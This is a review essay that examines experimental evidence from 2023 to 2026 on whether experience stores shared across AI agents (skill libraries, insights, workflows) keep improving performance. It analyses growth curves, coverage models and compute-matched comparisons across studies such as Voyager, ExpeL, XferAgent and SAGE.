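# Does experience pooled across AI agents keep compounding? The experimental evidence, 2023–2026

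## How agents store experience, and what compounding would look like

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. It reads the state of a web page, a code repository or a game, chooses an action, reads the result, and repeats until the task ends. Each running copy is called an agent instance, and the full record of one attempt (the actions, observations and outcome) is called a trajectory. The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, normally stay fixed while people use it. So if one instance spends an hour finding out that a website's refund form is under "account settings", the model doesn't retain the discovery, and the next instance has to find the form again.

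One remedy is an experience store, a collection of text or code saved outside the model that agents write to after tasks and read from before later ones. A store is pooled when more than one agent instance contributes to it. Thousands of copies of a model can run at once, so a pooled store could let all of them benefit from one copy's trial and error. The benefit might also compound, because better-informed agents solve harder tasks, and the records of those tasks inform later agents better still. Since 2023, experiments have tested whether performance grows this way as a store fills up, levels off, or falls.

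### The loop, step by step

*From Storage to Experience*, a survey of agent memory by Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026), gives a formula for the reading half of the loop. At each step the agent receives an observation *o* and fetches *m* = Retrieve(*M*, *o*) from the memory *M*. It then draws its next action from a probability distribution that depends on its standing instructions, *o* and *m*. The model itself does not change. Stored entries work only as extra text in the prompt, so they are useless unless the search finds them, and retrieving a wrong entry can do harm.

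With writing included, the cycle runs as follows:

1. An agent instance attempts a task.
2. Something judges the attempt. This can be the environment (a test suite passes, an item appears in a game inventory) or a second model call that reads the trajectory and gives a verdict.
3. The agent, or a separate model call, writes an entry. A raw-trajectory store keeps the record of the attempt and nothing inferred from it. Other stores keep something distilled: an insight (a general rule), a workflow (a reusable sequence of steps) or a skill (a packaged procedure that may include code).
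4. A later agent instance receives a new task. A search picks out relevant entries, usually by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts of similar meaning close together. The entries go into the agent's prompt.
5. That agent acts, and its own trajectory goes back through steps 2 and 3.

Some systems add consolidation, in which a model rewrites trajectories or earlier entries into shorter general lessons.

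Whether new experience can build on old depends partly on the kind of entry an agent stores. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of agent skills, defines a skill by four parts: a condition for when it applies, the procedure, a rule for when to stop, and an interface through which an agent or another skill can call it. The interface is the most obvious route to compounding, because a skill that calls older skills can do things that would take too long to work out from scratch.

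### Three founding systems

*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that plays Minecraft, where players gather materials and craft them into better and better tools. GPT-4 proposed increasingly difficult tasks, wrote a program for each one, ran it and revised it in response to errors. When another GPT-4 call judged the task complete, the agent saved the program in a skill library, indexed by an embedding of the program's description. For each new task, the agent retrieved the five most relevant programs and could use them in new code.

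Voyager found 63 different items in 160 prompting iterations, 3.3 times as many as the agents it was compared with. A running count of items can never go down, so the rise alone is weak evidence of improvement. Stronger evidence is that Voyager without its library tended to plateau in the later stages. With the library, Voyager took an average of 6 iterations to reach wooden tools, 11 to reach stone tools and 21 to reach iron tools, compared with 7, 9 and 29 without it. One of the three runs with the library reached diamond tools, and none without it did. The library seems to have mattered little early on and more later, as one would expect if skills build on skills. But there were only three runs per condition, and the spread at the iron stage was 7 iterations with the library and 11 without, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

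Wang and colleagues also put the agent in a new world with an empty inventory and gave it four new tasks. With the library, it solved them in all 12 attempts, taking 18 to 21 iterations on average. Without the library, it took 26 to 36 iterations and failed once. They then gave the library to AutoGPT, a different agent program, which solved 4 of 12 attempts after failing all 12 without it. This is an early sign that one agent's experience can help another, although only one agent had written the library.

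*ExpeL* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2023) stored one agent's successful trajectories from training tasks in full, along with a list of insights written by GPT-4. To find these insights, GPT-4 compared failed and successful attempts at the same task and looked for patterns across successes on different tasks. It could add, edit, upvote or downvote insights. Each new insight started with a score of two and dropped off the list at zero. At test time, the agent read the full list and the successful trajectories from the training tasks most similar to the current one.

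The agent trained on half of each task set and was tested on the held-out half, which had contributed nothing to the store. The no-memory baseline was the same kind of agent with no store to read. With the store, success rose from 28% to 39% on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several searches of Wikipedia, and from 40% to 59% on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. Insights alone did better than trajectories alone on HotpotQA (36% against 31%) but worse on ALFWorld (50% against 55%), possibly because question answering benefits more from general advice, and household chores from a concrete sequence of actions to copy.

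Zhao and colleagues report that performance improves consistently as ExpeL accumulates experience. On HotpotQA, insights drawn from a few ready-made examples gave no advantage over the baseline, experience from single attempts at the training tasks helped, and experience gathered with retries helped more. But retries change the kind of experience as well as the amount, because they produce matched pairs of failure and success on the same task. ExpeL also trained on only half of each set of 100 to 134 tasks, and 50 to 67 tasks are too few to show how a large store of experience performs.

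Wang, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Workflow Memory*, applied the idea to websites. After each task, a model judged whether the attempt had succeeded. If it had, GPT-4 extracted workflows from it and replaced the specifics with placeholders, so that the steps for buying dry cat food became a routine for finding any product. On WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on five websites, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best earlier agent without human-written knowledge of the sites succeeded 23.5% of the time, and a version of that agent that read pages in the same format as the new one succeeded 15.0% of the time. Many WebArena tasks are variations on one template, so a workflow might help only with near-copies of the task it came from. Wang and colleagues therefore ran a subset with one task per template, and the agent still did better, with 33.2% against 20.5%.

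They also claim compounding the most explicitly of the three groups. In their example, the agent first learned a workflow for finding a place by its name, then used it as the first steps of a workflow for getting the place's zip code. They call this "a snowball effect". Their growth curve for the map website climbs quickly over the first 40 or so tasks and then stabilises.

That curve plots average success over all tasks so far, so it can keep rising long after learning has stopped. If an agent solves 20% of its first 40 tasks and 50% of all later ones, its running average is 20% at task 40, 35% at task 80 and 42.5% at task 160. A flat running average does suggest that the agent is doing no better on recent tasks than on earlier ones. Success on the map tasks ended at 43.3%, so a lack of room for improvement doesn't explain the flattening. However, the curve also depends on task order, and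 the later tasks may have been harder. The zip code example shows that entries can build on each other, but the curve gives little reason to think that this kept raising success beyond the first few dozen tasks.

None of the three studies tested a large pool of contributors. Only one agent wrote to each store, and Agent Workflow Memory kept a separate store for every website. Later experiments shared an ExpeL-style store among several agents, and others found that workflow memory can fail at larger scale. The agents in the three studies ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now very old, so the size of the gains probably doesn't carry over to current models.

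Much of the benefit of stored experience depends on step 2, the judging, and this finding has held up. Removing self-verification from Voyager cut the number of items it discovered by 73%. Jiang and colleagues cite a 2026 benchmark, SkillsBench, in which curated skills raised success by 16.2 percentage points on average, while skills that models wrote for themselves lowered it by 1.3 points. Those models wrote their skills without repeated trial and checking. They contrast this with Voyager, which worked in a narrow environment where running the code quickly showed whether it was any good.

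### Defining the growth curve

To compare experiments, let P(n) be an agent's success rate on a fixed set of held-out tasks when it can read, but not write to, a store built from n experiences. This rate is averaged over repeated runs and over different samples of n experiences. The marginal gain from one more experience is P(n+1) − P(n).

Four shapes matter. The percentages here are invented, to show what each would look like.

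| Shape | Marginal gain | Success at n = 0, 100, 200, 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Compounding | Steady or growing | 20%, 24%, 30%, 39% |
| Diminishing gains | Positive but shrinking | 20%, 35%, 43%, 47% |
| Plateau | Falls to zero | 20%, 35%, 40%, 40% |
| Reversal | Turns negative after a peak | 20%, 35%, 40%, 33% |

Compounding here means that earlier stored experience makes later experience more valuable, so gains per added experience do not shrink. This is a stronger claim than "more experience helps". In all four rows, the agent does better with a store of 300 experiences than with none, so an experiment that compares only an empty store with a full one cannot distinguish between them.

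Another problem with success rates is that they cannot exceed 100%, so the curve must flatten eventually, even if the agent is learning as fast as ever. One way around this is to look at error rates. Going from 90% to 95% success and going from 95% to 97.5% both halve the failures, although the second step looks half as big on a success curve. Another way is to switch to harder tasks once the old ones get easy. A third is to use a score with no ceiling in reach, such as the number of items found in a game or the speed of a program.

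### A worked example: coverage

The simplest model of a growing store has no compounding in it, which makes it a useful thing to compare real curves with. Suppose tasks come in 100 equally common patterns. The agent masters a pattern the first time it meets it, never forgets it, and learns nothing about the other 99. Any given pattern has a 1% chance of turning up in each task, so the chance that it has not turned up after n tasks is 0.99^n. The share of patterns covered is therefore

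P(n) = 1 − 0.99^n

This gives about 63% at n = 100, 87% at n = 200 and 98% at n = 400. The first hundred experiences add 63 points, the second hundred add 23, and the next two hundred together add 12. The marginal gain is 0.01 × 0.99^n, which starts at one percentage point and shrinks with each task. It shrinks because more and more of the agent's tasks repeat something already in the store, not because the agent gets worse at learning.

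*Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (Novikov, 2026) derives this formula from a general model of experience. *Learning Curve Theory* (Hutter, 2021) had already derived it for an algorithm that only memorises examples. Novikov compares a language model with external memory to a cache whose hit rate is P(n), but adds that such a model also matches by meaning, which a plain cache does not.

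Both also work out what happens when some patterns are much rarer than others, as is likely for real tasks. If the second most common pattern turns up a quarter as often as the first, the third a ninth as often, and so on without end, the uncovered share shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. It is about 7% after 100 tasks, 3.5% after 400 and 1.7% after 1,600, so halving the uncovered share takes four times as many tasks. Progress is quick at first and then so slow that it could easily look like a plateau on a graph, though it never quite stops.

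If ten agents share a store and each does 40 tasks, they reach n = 400 together, and each can draw on 98% coverage. An agent working alone has only 33% coverage after its 40 tasks. The difference comes entirely from reaching n = 400 sooner, since a single agent that did 400 tasks itself would also have 98% coverage. In this model, pooling speeds up the curve without changing its shape. The advantage shrinks to less than two percentage points once each agent has done 400 tasks, because an agent working alone would by then have 98% coverage.

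### Telling compounding apart from coverage

Novikov's model has a variant that does compound. If the chance of mastering a new situation is proportional to the share *L* already mastered, then each experience adds an amount proportional to *L*(1 − *L*). The curve is S-shaped, with gains that grow until *L* reaches 50% and then shrink as it nears the ceiling. Dividing the gain by the remaining error, 1 − *L*, removes the effect of the ceiling and leaves a number proportional to *L*, which keeps rising. In the coverage example this ratio is constant, since every experience removes 1% of the remaining error, and with rare patterns it falls. The fraction of remaining failures that each new experience removes is therefore a better measure of compounding than the percentage points it adds to the success rate.

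It can still mislead, because the scoring can create an S-shape on its own, as Novikov points out for pass/fail scales in general. If a task in the 100-pattern example counts as passed only when the store covers all five of its steps, each with its own pattern, the pass rate is roughly the coverage to the fifth power: 1% at n = 50, 10% at n = 100, 49% at n = 200 and 91% at n = 400. For a while this looks like rapid compounding, even after the correction for the ceiling, but the agent is still picking up individual patterns at the same slowing rate as before. Scores for partial progress would show that slowdown.

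More generally, Novikov shows that quite different mechanisms can produce curves of the same shape, so a curve alone isn't enough to tell how the learning works. A more direct test would hold n fixed and compare two stores, only one of which let its writers read earlier entries while they worked. If experience compounds through the loop, that store should hold better entries. Voyager's comparison with and without its library is fairly close to this test, on a small scale.

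Reversal needs a different explanation. Novikov proves that in the basic model a curve can fall only if the learner forgets or the mix of situations changes. A store could "forget" if a rewrite deletes a useful lesson, or if the search stops finding it among thousands of others. The model also leaves out interference between lessons and transfer between situations, so it can't capture a bad entry that worsens performance on tasks the agent used to get right. Luo and colleagues cite evidence that unrestricted memory growth harms agents in much this way, as errors spread through the store.

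Performance can also fall with more experience in ordinary machine learning, where the experience is training data. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (Viering and Loog, 2021) found many curves that follow a power law or an exponential, and some where performance gets worse with more data, and concluded that no universal shape exists. *A Survey of Learning Curves with Bad Behavior* (2022) covers cases in which performance worsens on average, so one unlucky batch of data can't explain them. These results concern models in training and don't carry over directly to text stores, but they are a reason not to assume that more experience always helps.

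### More experience, or more contributors?

The effect of more experience is easily confused with the effect of more contributors. Adding experience means increasing n with the same contributors, whereas adding contributors means dividing the writing among more agents while n stays the same. A pool of ten agents usually changes both at once, since ten agents produce ten times as many trajectories as one. Separating the two effects requires a compute-matched comparison, in which both sides get the same total number of attempts, for example ten agents with 40 tasks each against one agent with 400.

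In the coverage example that comparison is a tie, because identical agents that get the same mix of tasks are interchangeable. But agents built on different models fail in different places, and agents with different users get different tasks, so 400 experiences from a varied group could cover more than 400 from one source. The varied experiences could also contradict each other, or fill the store with lessons that work only for the model that wrote them.

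Working in parallel also has a drawback, because ten agents that start at the same moment all read the same store, and none can use what the other nine are learning. Their 400 experiences arrive in 40 rounds of ten, whereas a lone agent can build each attempt on all the earlier ones. This doesn't affect final coverage. If the value comes from entries that build on earlier entries, however, as with Voyager's skills, the pool gathers experience faster but has fewer chances to build on it.

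## Ten agents sharing one store, and what more contributors add

Wu, Tam and colleagues (2024), in *StreamBench*, ran an early experiment on a store filled by different models. They gave three cheap models of the time, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Claude 3 Haiku, seven sets of tasks, including database queries, Python problems and medical diagnosis. Tasks arrived one at a time, and the only feedback was whether the answer was right. Right answers went into the store with their questions, and for each new question a search copied the 4 or 16 most similar pairs into the prompt. Wrong answers were left out because including them lowered accuracy, even when the prompt labelled them as wrong.

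In one condition, each model worked through all the tasks with its own memory. In the other, the three models took turns, one task at a time, and shared a memory. Each memory drew on the same number of attempts, so the comparison is close to compute-matched.

| Tasks | Own memory, average of three models | Own memory, best model | Shared memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spider (database queries) | 74.6% | 76.5% | 75.7% |
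| CoSQL (database queries) | 55.1% | 55.4% | 55.2% |
| BIRD (database queries) | 35.3% | 37.6% | 36.4% |
| DS-1000 (Python) | 41.3% | 46.2% | 43.1% |
| ToolBench (tool use) | 71.3% | 74.0% | 75.9% |
| DDXPlus (diagnosis) | 70.6% | 76.0% | 83.5% |
| HotpotQA (questions) | 54.8% | 57.2% | 55.2% |

Sharing beat the three-model average on all seven sets, but by roughly a point or less on four of them. On five sets, the best single model with its own memory scored higher than the shared run. The other two models gave two thirds of the answers in the shared run, so its lower score doesn't show that sharing hurt the best model. But anyone who could pick the best model for the job had little reason to run all three, except for tool use and diagnosis.

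The diagnosis test has 1,764 patient profiles and 49 possible diagnoses. The models had trouble with different conditions. GPT-3.5 was good at recognising acute rhinosinusitis but struggled with the chronic form, which Claude could identify. Gemini did well on upper respiratory tract infections, another weak point of GPT-3.5. A memory of all three models' right answers therefore included examples that one model alone would rarely have produced.

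Wu and colleagues also kept the three models taking turns but filled the memory with only one model's answers. That model answered every case in the background, so the memory still drew on 1,764 attempts. Accuracy was 65.3% when GPT-3.5 wrote the memory, 72.1% when Gemini did, 81.5% when Claude did, and 83.5% when all three did. Changing the single writer shifted accuracy by up to 16 points, while adding the other two models to Claude raised it by 2. Each score has a standard error of about 0.9 points, so the 2-point gain could partly be luck. The models are also very old. GPT-4o, using only its own memory, reached 92.0% on the same cases.

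### Ten copies of one agent

In *Revolutionizing Long-Term Memory in AI*, Yamanaka, Miyashita and colleagues (2026) modified ExpeL, the agent that stores successful trajectories and the insights it draws from them, so that ten copies could read and write one store. Because the copies were identical, any benefit from sharing could not come from mixing models.

The ten agents answered the same 50 HotpotQA questions, each in its own random order. In each of 50 rounds, the agents took turns answering one question each. For comparison, a lone agent answered 500 questions in a row, taken from the same ten shuffled lists, interleaved. Yamanaka and colleagues ran both versions eight times and averaged the results. They measured the running average of success over all questions so far. For the group, they plotted this for the last agent in each round, because that agent could read everything the others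 had written.

The group reached 0.62 after 50 questions per agent, or 500 in total. The lone agent also needed 500 questions to reach 0.62. Each agent in the group therefore made a tenth as many attempts, which would matter if the agents belonged to ten different users. But because the totals and scores were equal, there is no sign that the agents learned more per attempt by sharing the work. The coverage model predicts this result for interchangeable agents.

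The design made any other result unlikely. An ExpeL agent carries only the store's contents from one question to the next, so ten copies taking turns do almost exactly what one agent does working through the interleaved list. Taking turns also avoids the drawback of working in parallel, but ten agents that wait for each other take about as long as one.

The 0.62 success rate is also a limited measure of learning, because the experiment used only 50 different questions. After ten rounds, the chance that no agent has yet met a given question is 0.8^10, or about 11%. So for the last four fifths of the experiment, the agents were mostly answering questions that had already produced entries in the store, and their success on new questions could be much lower. The 0.62 is a running average, not the agents' success rate at the end. Yamanaka and colleagues also work for Kioxia, which makes flash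 memory and solid-state drives, and they use the experiment to argue for storing much more experience. These points don't make the tie implausible, but they make the experiment weak evidence that sharing keeps improving agents.

### Merging and ranking many agents' entries

Entries from different agents often overlap, and some are useful only to the agent that wrote them. In *XferAgent*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) built a system that tries to address both problems. Each agent has a private store, and all the agents contribute to a shared one. After each task, a model writes an entry that describes either a strategy that worked or a failed strategy to avoid. The system removes the original task, the final answer and the full trajectory before it shares the entry.

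It then compares the new entry's embedding with those of shared entries of the same type (success or failure). If none is similar enough, the new entry stays separate. If exactly one is, the two merge. If several are, the new entry merges with the closest only if that one is closer than the next by a set margin. Otherwise it stays separate, which lowers the risk of blending lessons that merely sound alike. A merged entry keeps a list of its contributors and a separate record of results for each agent that used it.

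When an agent gets a new task, the system finds shared entries that resemble the task and follows links from these to related entries. It ranks them by how strongly they connect to the task, how many other agents contributed them, and how well other agents did with them in the prompt. The last of these scores is

(successes + κ × prior) / (uses + κ)

where the prior is a starting guess and κ is the number of uses that the guess counts for. In the version for household tasks, the prior is 0.5 and κ is 2. An entry that no one has used scores 0.5. One that other agents used four times, with three successes, scores (3 + 1)/(4 + 2), or 0.67.

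The agent then uses the other agents' score as the prior for its own. If it has used that entry twice and failed both times, the entry's score for this agent falls to (0 + 2 × 0.67)/(2 + 2), or 0.33. The agent therefore relies on other agents' results at first, then increasingly on its own. One weakness is that a success counts in favour of every entry in the prompt, whether or not the entry helped, so entries that come up on easy tasks look better than they are.

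### Two, four and eight contributors

Li and colleagues tested pools of different sizes on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web searches, reading files and several steps of reasoning. In each pool, half the contributors ran on the agent program SmolAgents and half on another, OWL. All of them used the model GPT-5.6 Luna. Each contributor learned from 20 questions drawn at random from the same 105. One fixed agent, also the first contributor, then read the shared store alongside its own entries and answered 60 held-out questions.

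| Contributors | Attempts behind the store | Different questions behind the store (expected) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 36 | 40.4% |
| 4 | 80 | 60 | 47.2% |
| 8 | 160 | 86 | 55.0% |

The curve doesn't flatten, but total experience grew along with the number of contributors. A single agent that had worked through the same number of questions might have produced an equally good store, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the two effects. They also can't isolate the benefit of mixing agent programs, because every pool had the same mix.

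The gains also show no sign of compounding. Going from two to four contributors added 0.17 points of accuracy per extra attempt, and going from four to eight added 0.10. But the randomly drawn questions overlap more as the pool grows, and the gain per extra *different* question stayed at about 0.3 points. Repeated questions could therefore explain the slowdown, as in the coverage model, though the data are too noisy to be sure.

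With 60 questions, each accuracy has a sampling error of roughly six points. The percentages are also unweighted averages of three difficulty levels, so the 13 hardest questions count as much as the 29 in the middle level. The agent went from two right answers to four on the hardest questions, and those two extra answers account for about 5 of the 14.6 points gained.

Another test by Li and colleagues shows the noise more directly. They varied two settings of the system on 45 questions, but neither affected which entries the agent received. Accuracy still ranged from 46.7% to 57.8% over the five runs, so each seven- or eight-point step in the table could be chance. The total rise of 14.6 points is harder to explain that way, and I would guess that some of it is real.

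### Whether the shared entries help at all

On the full GAIA test of 301 questions, also with GPT-5.6 Luna, XferAgent scored 52.16%, against 48.17% for the same agent without memory, a difference of 12 questions. All five rival memory methods that Li and colleagues tried scored below the agent without memory, at 41.86% to 47.51%, so stored experience can easily do a capable model more harm than good. XferAgent's ranking by past results seems to account for a large part of its gain, since removing the ranking returned the score to exactly 48.17%.

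XferAgent also beat no memory in three other comparisons, by 2 points on GAIA with a weaker model, 4 points on household tasks, and 3.3 points (two problems out of 60) on a coding test. None of these gains is convincing on its own, but luck alone is a less likely explanation when all four comparisons favor XferAgent.

Li and colleagues then removed one source of experience at a time. With only the shared store, the agent scored 50.83%. With only its private store, it scored 46.84%, less than with no memory. They conclude that local experience contributed more strongly, but their table shows the opposite. Removing the shared store lowered the score by 5.3 points, while removing the private store lowered it by 1.3.

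The amount of experience differs here too, and the shared store could have done better because it was larger, so the result is weaker evidence for pooling than it looks. Li and colleagues gave each difficulty level to a separate agent, so the private stores drew on 53, 86 and 26 questions. With the shared store, the agent for the hardest level could learn from the other agents' 139 questions as well as its own 26.

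They also ran XferAgent three times over the same 165 GAIA questions, updating the stores as it went. The share of questions solved was 56.36% after the first pass, 67.88% after the second and 74.55% after the third. But a question counted as solved if the agent had got it right at least once, so the score could not fall. The agent without memory, which scored 52.12%, had only one try. If it had a 52% chance of success on every question at every try, three tries would bring it to 89%. Real questions differ in difficulty, so the true figure would be lower, but retries alone could plausibly produce much or all of the rise. Later passes could also draw on lessons from earlier attempts at the same question. Even taken at face value, the gains shrank, with the second pass solving 26% of the questions still unsolved and the third solving 21%.

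### Varying how many agents take part

In *Federation over Text*, Yao, Rabbani and colleagues (2026) plotted performance against the share of agents that contribute. Each agent in their system works on its own task and writes a short account of its reasoning. A server merges the accounts into a library of general insights and sends it back to all the agents. As more agents contributed, performance rose on the original tasks, on held-out tasks from the same benchmark and on a different benchmark. But each extra contributor also brought an extra task, so the curve reflects the amount of experience as much as the number of contributors.

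Adding contributors didn't help every method. Yao and colleagues also tested two rival sharing systems, CORAL and FederatedSkills, and found signs that the systems' lessons fitted the original tasks too closely and could lower performance on held-out tasks.

Merging insights across agents seemed to matter a great deal on one benchmark and little on the second. With the same agents and tasks, the agents succeeded on 92.2% of held-out office and research tasks when the server merged insights across agents, 77.4% when it condensed each agent's accounts separately, and 84.7% without any library. On the second benchmark, they scored 74.7 with the merged library, 73.7 with the separately condensed one, and 56.5 without a library. The large gap on the held-out tasks could be due to the length of the libraries rather than the combination of different agents' ideas. The separately condensed library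 was about 20 times as long, at 40,000 tokens (word fragments) against 2,000, so a reader could have had more trouble finding what it needed.

Yao and colleagues also tried a much larger pool of 2,500 agents working on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields. The merged library raised Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small model, from 53.5% to 69.0% on a separate set of graduate-level science questions. Condensing each agent's accounts separately gave only 57.7%. A library from thousands of contributors can help on new tasks, but the researchers compared only one pool size with no pool.

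A weak contributor can make a pool worse. DeepSeek V4 Flash succeeded on 84.7% of the held-out office and research tasks by itself, but on 69.4% when it read unmerged accounts from Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a weaker model. With a merged library from the same model, it reached 87.4%. Yao and colleagues think merging filtered out some of the weaker model's errors. This is plausible, since the server can compare many accounts before it writes an insight.

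### Larger teams on the same task

Adding agents can also mean putting more of them on each task. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* by running teams of one, three, five and seven agents through a series of 16 research tasks. The teams used LLMA-Mem, a team memory system that saves a record of each task, periodically turns similar successes into general procedures, and tracks which agents are good at what. The scores below combine the quality of the result and of the team's communication, both graded by Claude Sonnet 4.5.

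| Model | 1 agent | 3 agents | 5 agents | 7 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.8 | 59.0 | 62.6 | 62.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 49.0 | 54.5 | 57.8 | 58.8 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 35.6 | 34.5 | 43.3 | 55.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 53.2 | 59.2 | 58.5 | 61.0 |

Larger teams generally scored higher, but Wu and colleagues emphasise that a larger team sometimes does worse. They argue that a smaller team can overtake a larger one if it learns better from experience. The table contains three such dips, but each is about a point or less, on 16 tasks, so I wouldn't read much into them.

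It is much less clear that learning from experience contributed to this. The score is an average of running averages, so it weights early tasks heavily and can hardly detect what a team has learned by the end. Over 16 tasks, the first task, when the memory is still empty, counts for 21% of the total, the first four together for 57%, and the last for 0.4%.

All the teams in this test also had memory, so we can't tell how much of the difference between team sizes came from it. For three of the four models, the quality of the result alone barely changed between one agent and seven (from 77.1 to 78.2 for Claude, for example). The seven-agent teams used five to seven times as many tokens per task as a single agent. With the same number of tokens, one agent could have worked through several times as many tasks and learned from all of them, but Wu and colleagues didn't run that comparison.

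They compared private and shared memory directly on 100 coding tasks with Qwen3-32B. The score was 49.4 with private memories for each team member, 48.6 with one shared memory, 46.9 with a mixture of the two, and 48.0 with no memory. They attribute this to team members having different roles, since a lesson one agent learned while debugging can mislead another that is planning the work. That makes sense, but the differences are small and come from a single model. If the explanation is right, it applies less to pools like XferAgent's, where each agent handles a whole task alone.

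### When a different system adds to the store

Zeng, Hua and colleagues (*EpiCon*, 2026) tested whether an agent program benefits when a second program adds to the store the first one built. They used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and DeepSeek-Harness, a similar program from DeepSeek, both running the model Qwen3.8-27B. The tasks, such as reading documents, turning charts into code and solving maths problems with figures, involve images. One program built a store of experience from 1,000 questions. The other used that store and added experience from 1,000 new questions. The first program then answered 4,388 held-out questions from 11 benchmarks, once with the original store and once with the enlarged one.

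The other program's contributions raised Codex's average score by 2.1 points, from 53.5 to 55.7 (the figures are rounded), and DeepSeek-Harness's by 3.2 points, from 53.4 to 56.6. But they also doubled the number of questions behind the store. Zeng and colleagues didn't have the first program add the second thousand questions itself, which would have shown whether a *different* contributor matters. They describe their result as the overall effect of changing and expanding the store.

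More than half of Codex's gain came from one benchmark of questions about long documents, where its score rose from 66.1% with the original store to 80.3% with the enlarged one. Codex had scored 79.5% on that benchmark with no store, so most of that rise only recovered what it had lost with the original store. The gain for DeepSeek-Harness is more convincing, because most of its improved scores were also higher than its scores without a store.

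Other results in the same paper allow a comparison of stores built from equal amounts of experience. DeepSeek-Harness averaged 50.4 without a store, 53.4 with a store it built from 1,000 questions, and 54.6 with the store Codex built from the same questions. Codex running Gemma 4 31B averaged 44.0 without a store, 48.2 with its own, and 47.2 with the one from Codex running Qwen. The two stores' averages differed by about a point in each case, so another system's experience was about as useful as an agent's own.

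Almost all of DeepSeek-Harness's gain from using Codex's store instead of its own came from ParseBench, a test of extracting document contents, where it scored 65.7% rather than 53.6%. Codex is the stronger agent at this task. When DeepSeek-Harness added to Codex's store, Codex's ParseBench score fell from 63.4% to 58.9%. As in StreamBench's diagnosis test, the benefit seems to depend less on the number of contributors than on whether the new one is better at the task.

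## Five different models reading each other's histories

If a pool helps mainly by giving agents access to a more capable agent at the task, the weaker members of a mixed group should gain and the strongest should gain little or nothing. A relevant experiment in *SAGE* (Pan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used agents from five model families: DeepSeek-V3.2, ByteDance's Doubao, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Moonshot's Kimi-K2.5. The agents repeated a task over several rounds and could read histories (records of earlier attempts and their results) between rounds.

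In the group condition, each agent could read the histories of all five. In the solo condition, an agent could read only its own history but got as many attempts as the whole group, so the comparison was compute-matched.

### Why the solo agent gets extra attempts

If five agents play a game, read each other's records and play again, their best score may go up because they learned from each other, or because five agents play more games than one. If scores vary randomly around a fixed mean, the best of five will average about 1.2 standard deviations above it, even if no agent learns anything.

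*Think Offline, Act in Real Time* (2026) tested language models as developers that wrote and improved programs to play video games. Over 170 tasks, a single developer's programs got 47.8% of the way through a task on average. A team of four developers, who exchanged code and test results midway, reached 59.8%, counting the best program from the four. Four developers who worked separately, with the same total limits on submissions and output, reached 65.2%, so the team's 12-point gain over a single developer isn't evidence that sharing helped. At least one of the four separate developers succeeded on 76 tasks, compared with 67 for the team.

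Sharing may have made the four programs more alike, which is a disadvantage for someone who needs one good program and will use only the best. It could still have raised the average developer's score, which matters more to a company that runs an agent for each of its customers.

SAGE gives each solo agent as many attempts as all five group members have together, so training five solo agents takes five times as many attempts as training the group. Even a tie would be useful, because the group would produce five agents as good as the solo ones with a fifth of the attempts. The ten copies of ExpeL saved attempts in a similar way. A win for the group would also show that other agents' attempts can be worth more to an agent than the same number of its own.

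### A research task, a trading game and a board game

The first of the three test settings was MLR-Bench, a benchmark of open-ended machine-learning research. To save money, Pan and colleagues used only one of its tasks, which they picked at random. Its topic came from a 2023 workshop about machine learning and regulation. They ran the group condition five times, along with five matched solo runs. The judges, Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi-K2.5, were also contestants, so they may have favored work in their own style.

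DrugWars is a trading game that lasts 30 in-game days. The agent starts with $5,000 in cash and an equal debt, and buys and sells six goods in six places. Unless a special event changes its price, a good costs the same everywhere on a given day, so profit comes mainly from holding goods until the price rises. At most one event a day changes prices, such as a surge in demand that multiplies a price by 2.3. Muggers can take 10% of the agent's cash. All agents in a round face the same prices and encounters.

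The score is cash minus debt at the end. The debt grows by 4% a day and money in the bank by 3%, so an agent should repay what it owes before it saves. If it never repays, it will owe about $16,000 by the end. Unsold goods count for nothing, so it should also sell everything before the game ends. An agent can learn rules like these from one good record, which makes DrugWars a favorable setting for sharing but also means that agents could soon have nothing left to learn from each other.

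In Splendor, players collect gems and use them to buy cards, racing to 15 points. Each of the 16 rounds consisted of five four-player games, with a different agent sitting out each time, so every agent played 64 games. The agents could read histories before a game but not during it. A ranking among the five can't show whether the whole group is improving, because an agent can move up only if another moves down. Pan and colleagues used Splendor mainly to check whether agents learn only to beat particular opponents, and found that their improvement was more general.

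### Gains for two agents and a loss for the best solo learner

On the research task, no agent had a confirmed advantage from reading its peers' histories. An advantage is confirmed if its 95% confidence interval lies entirely above zero. This is weak evidence that sharing doesn't help with research. Even with five results per agent in each condition, a standard test would usually miss any effect smaller than about 1.4 times the standard deviation between runs. One task also can't represent research in general.

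In DrugWars, reading the group's histories helped DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4 and hurt Kimi-K2.5, with intervals that excluded zero for all three. The intervals for Doubao and Gemini included zero, so the histories could have helped or hurt them. If sharing had no effect and the five comparisons were independent, the chance of three or more intervals excluding zero would be about 0.1%. The comparisons aren't fully independent because the agents read each other's records, but chance is still an unlikely explanation for all three results.

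Kimi-K2.5 was also the best solo learner. Pan and colleagues write in their abstract that the strongest agent "does not exceed its self-evolution ceiling", but their results confirm that it did worse in the group than alone. This isn't very surprising, given the design. When Kimi joined the group, it gave up four fifths of its own attempts and got the attempts of agents that did worse alone, which could help only if those agents had found something Kimi would have missed.

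So the loss doesn't show that reading peers' histories is harmful in itself. One could test this by letting Kimi keep all its solo attempts and adding the other agents' histories. If its score still fell, the extra reading would be the cause. If it rose, the peers' histories would be useful to Kimi, though less so than the same number of its own attempts.

### Which records to pass on

Pan and colleagues also varied what the agents could read from earlier rounds of DrugWars. These are the average scores of the five agents:

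| What agents could read | Mean score | Change from no history |
|---|---|---|
| No history | 28.2 | |
| A summary | 33.0 | +4.8 |
| Full history | 38.6 | +10.4 |
| The leaderboard | 43.4 | +15.2 |
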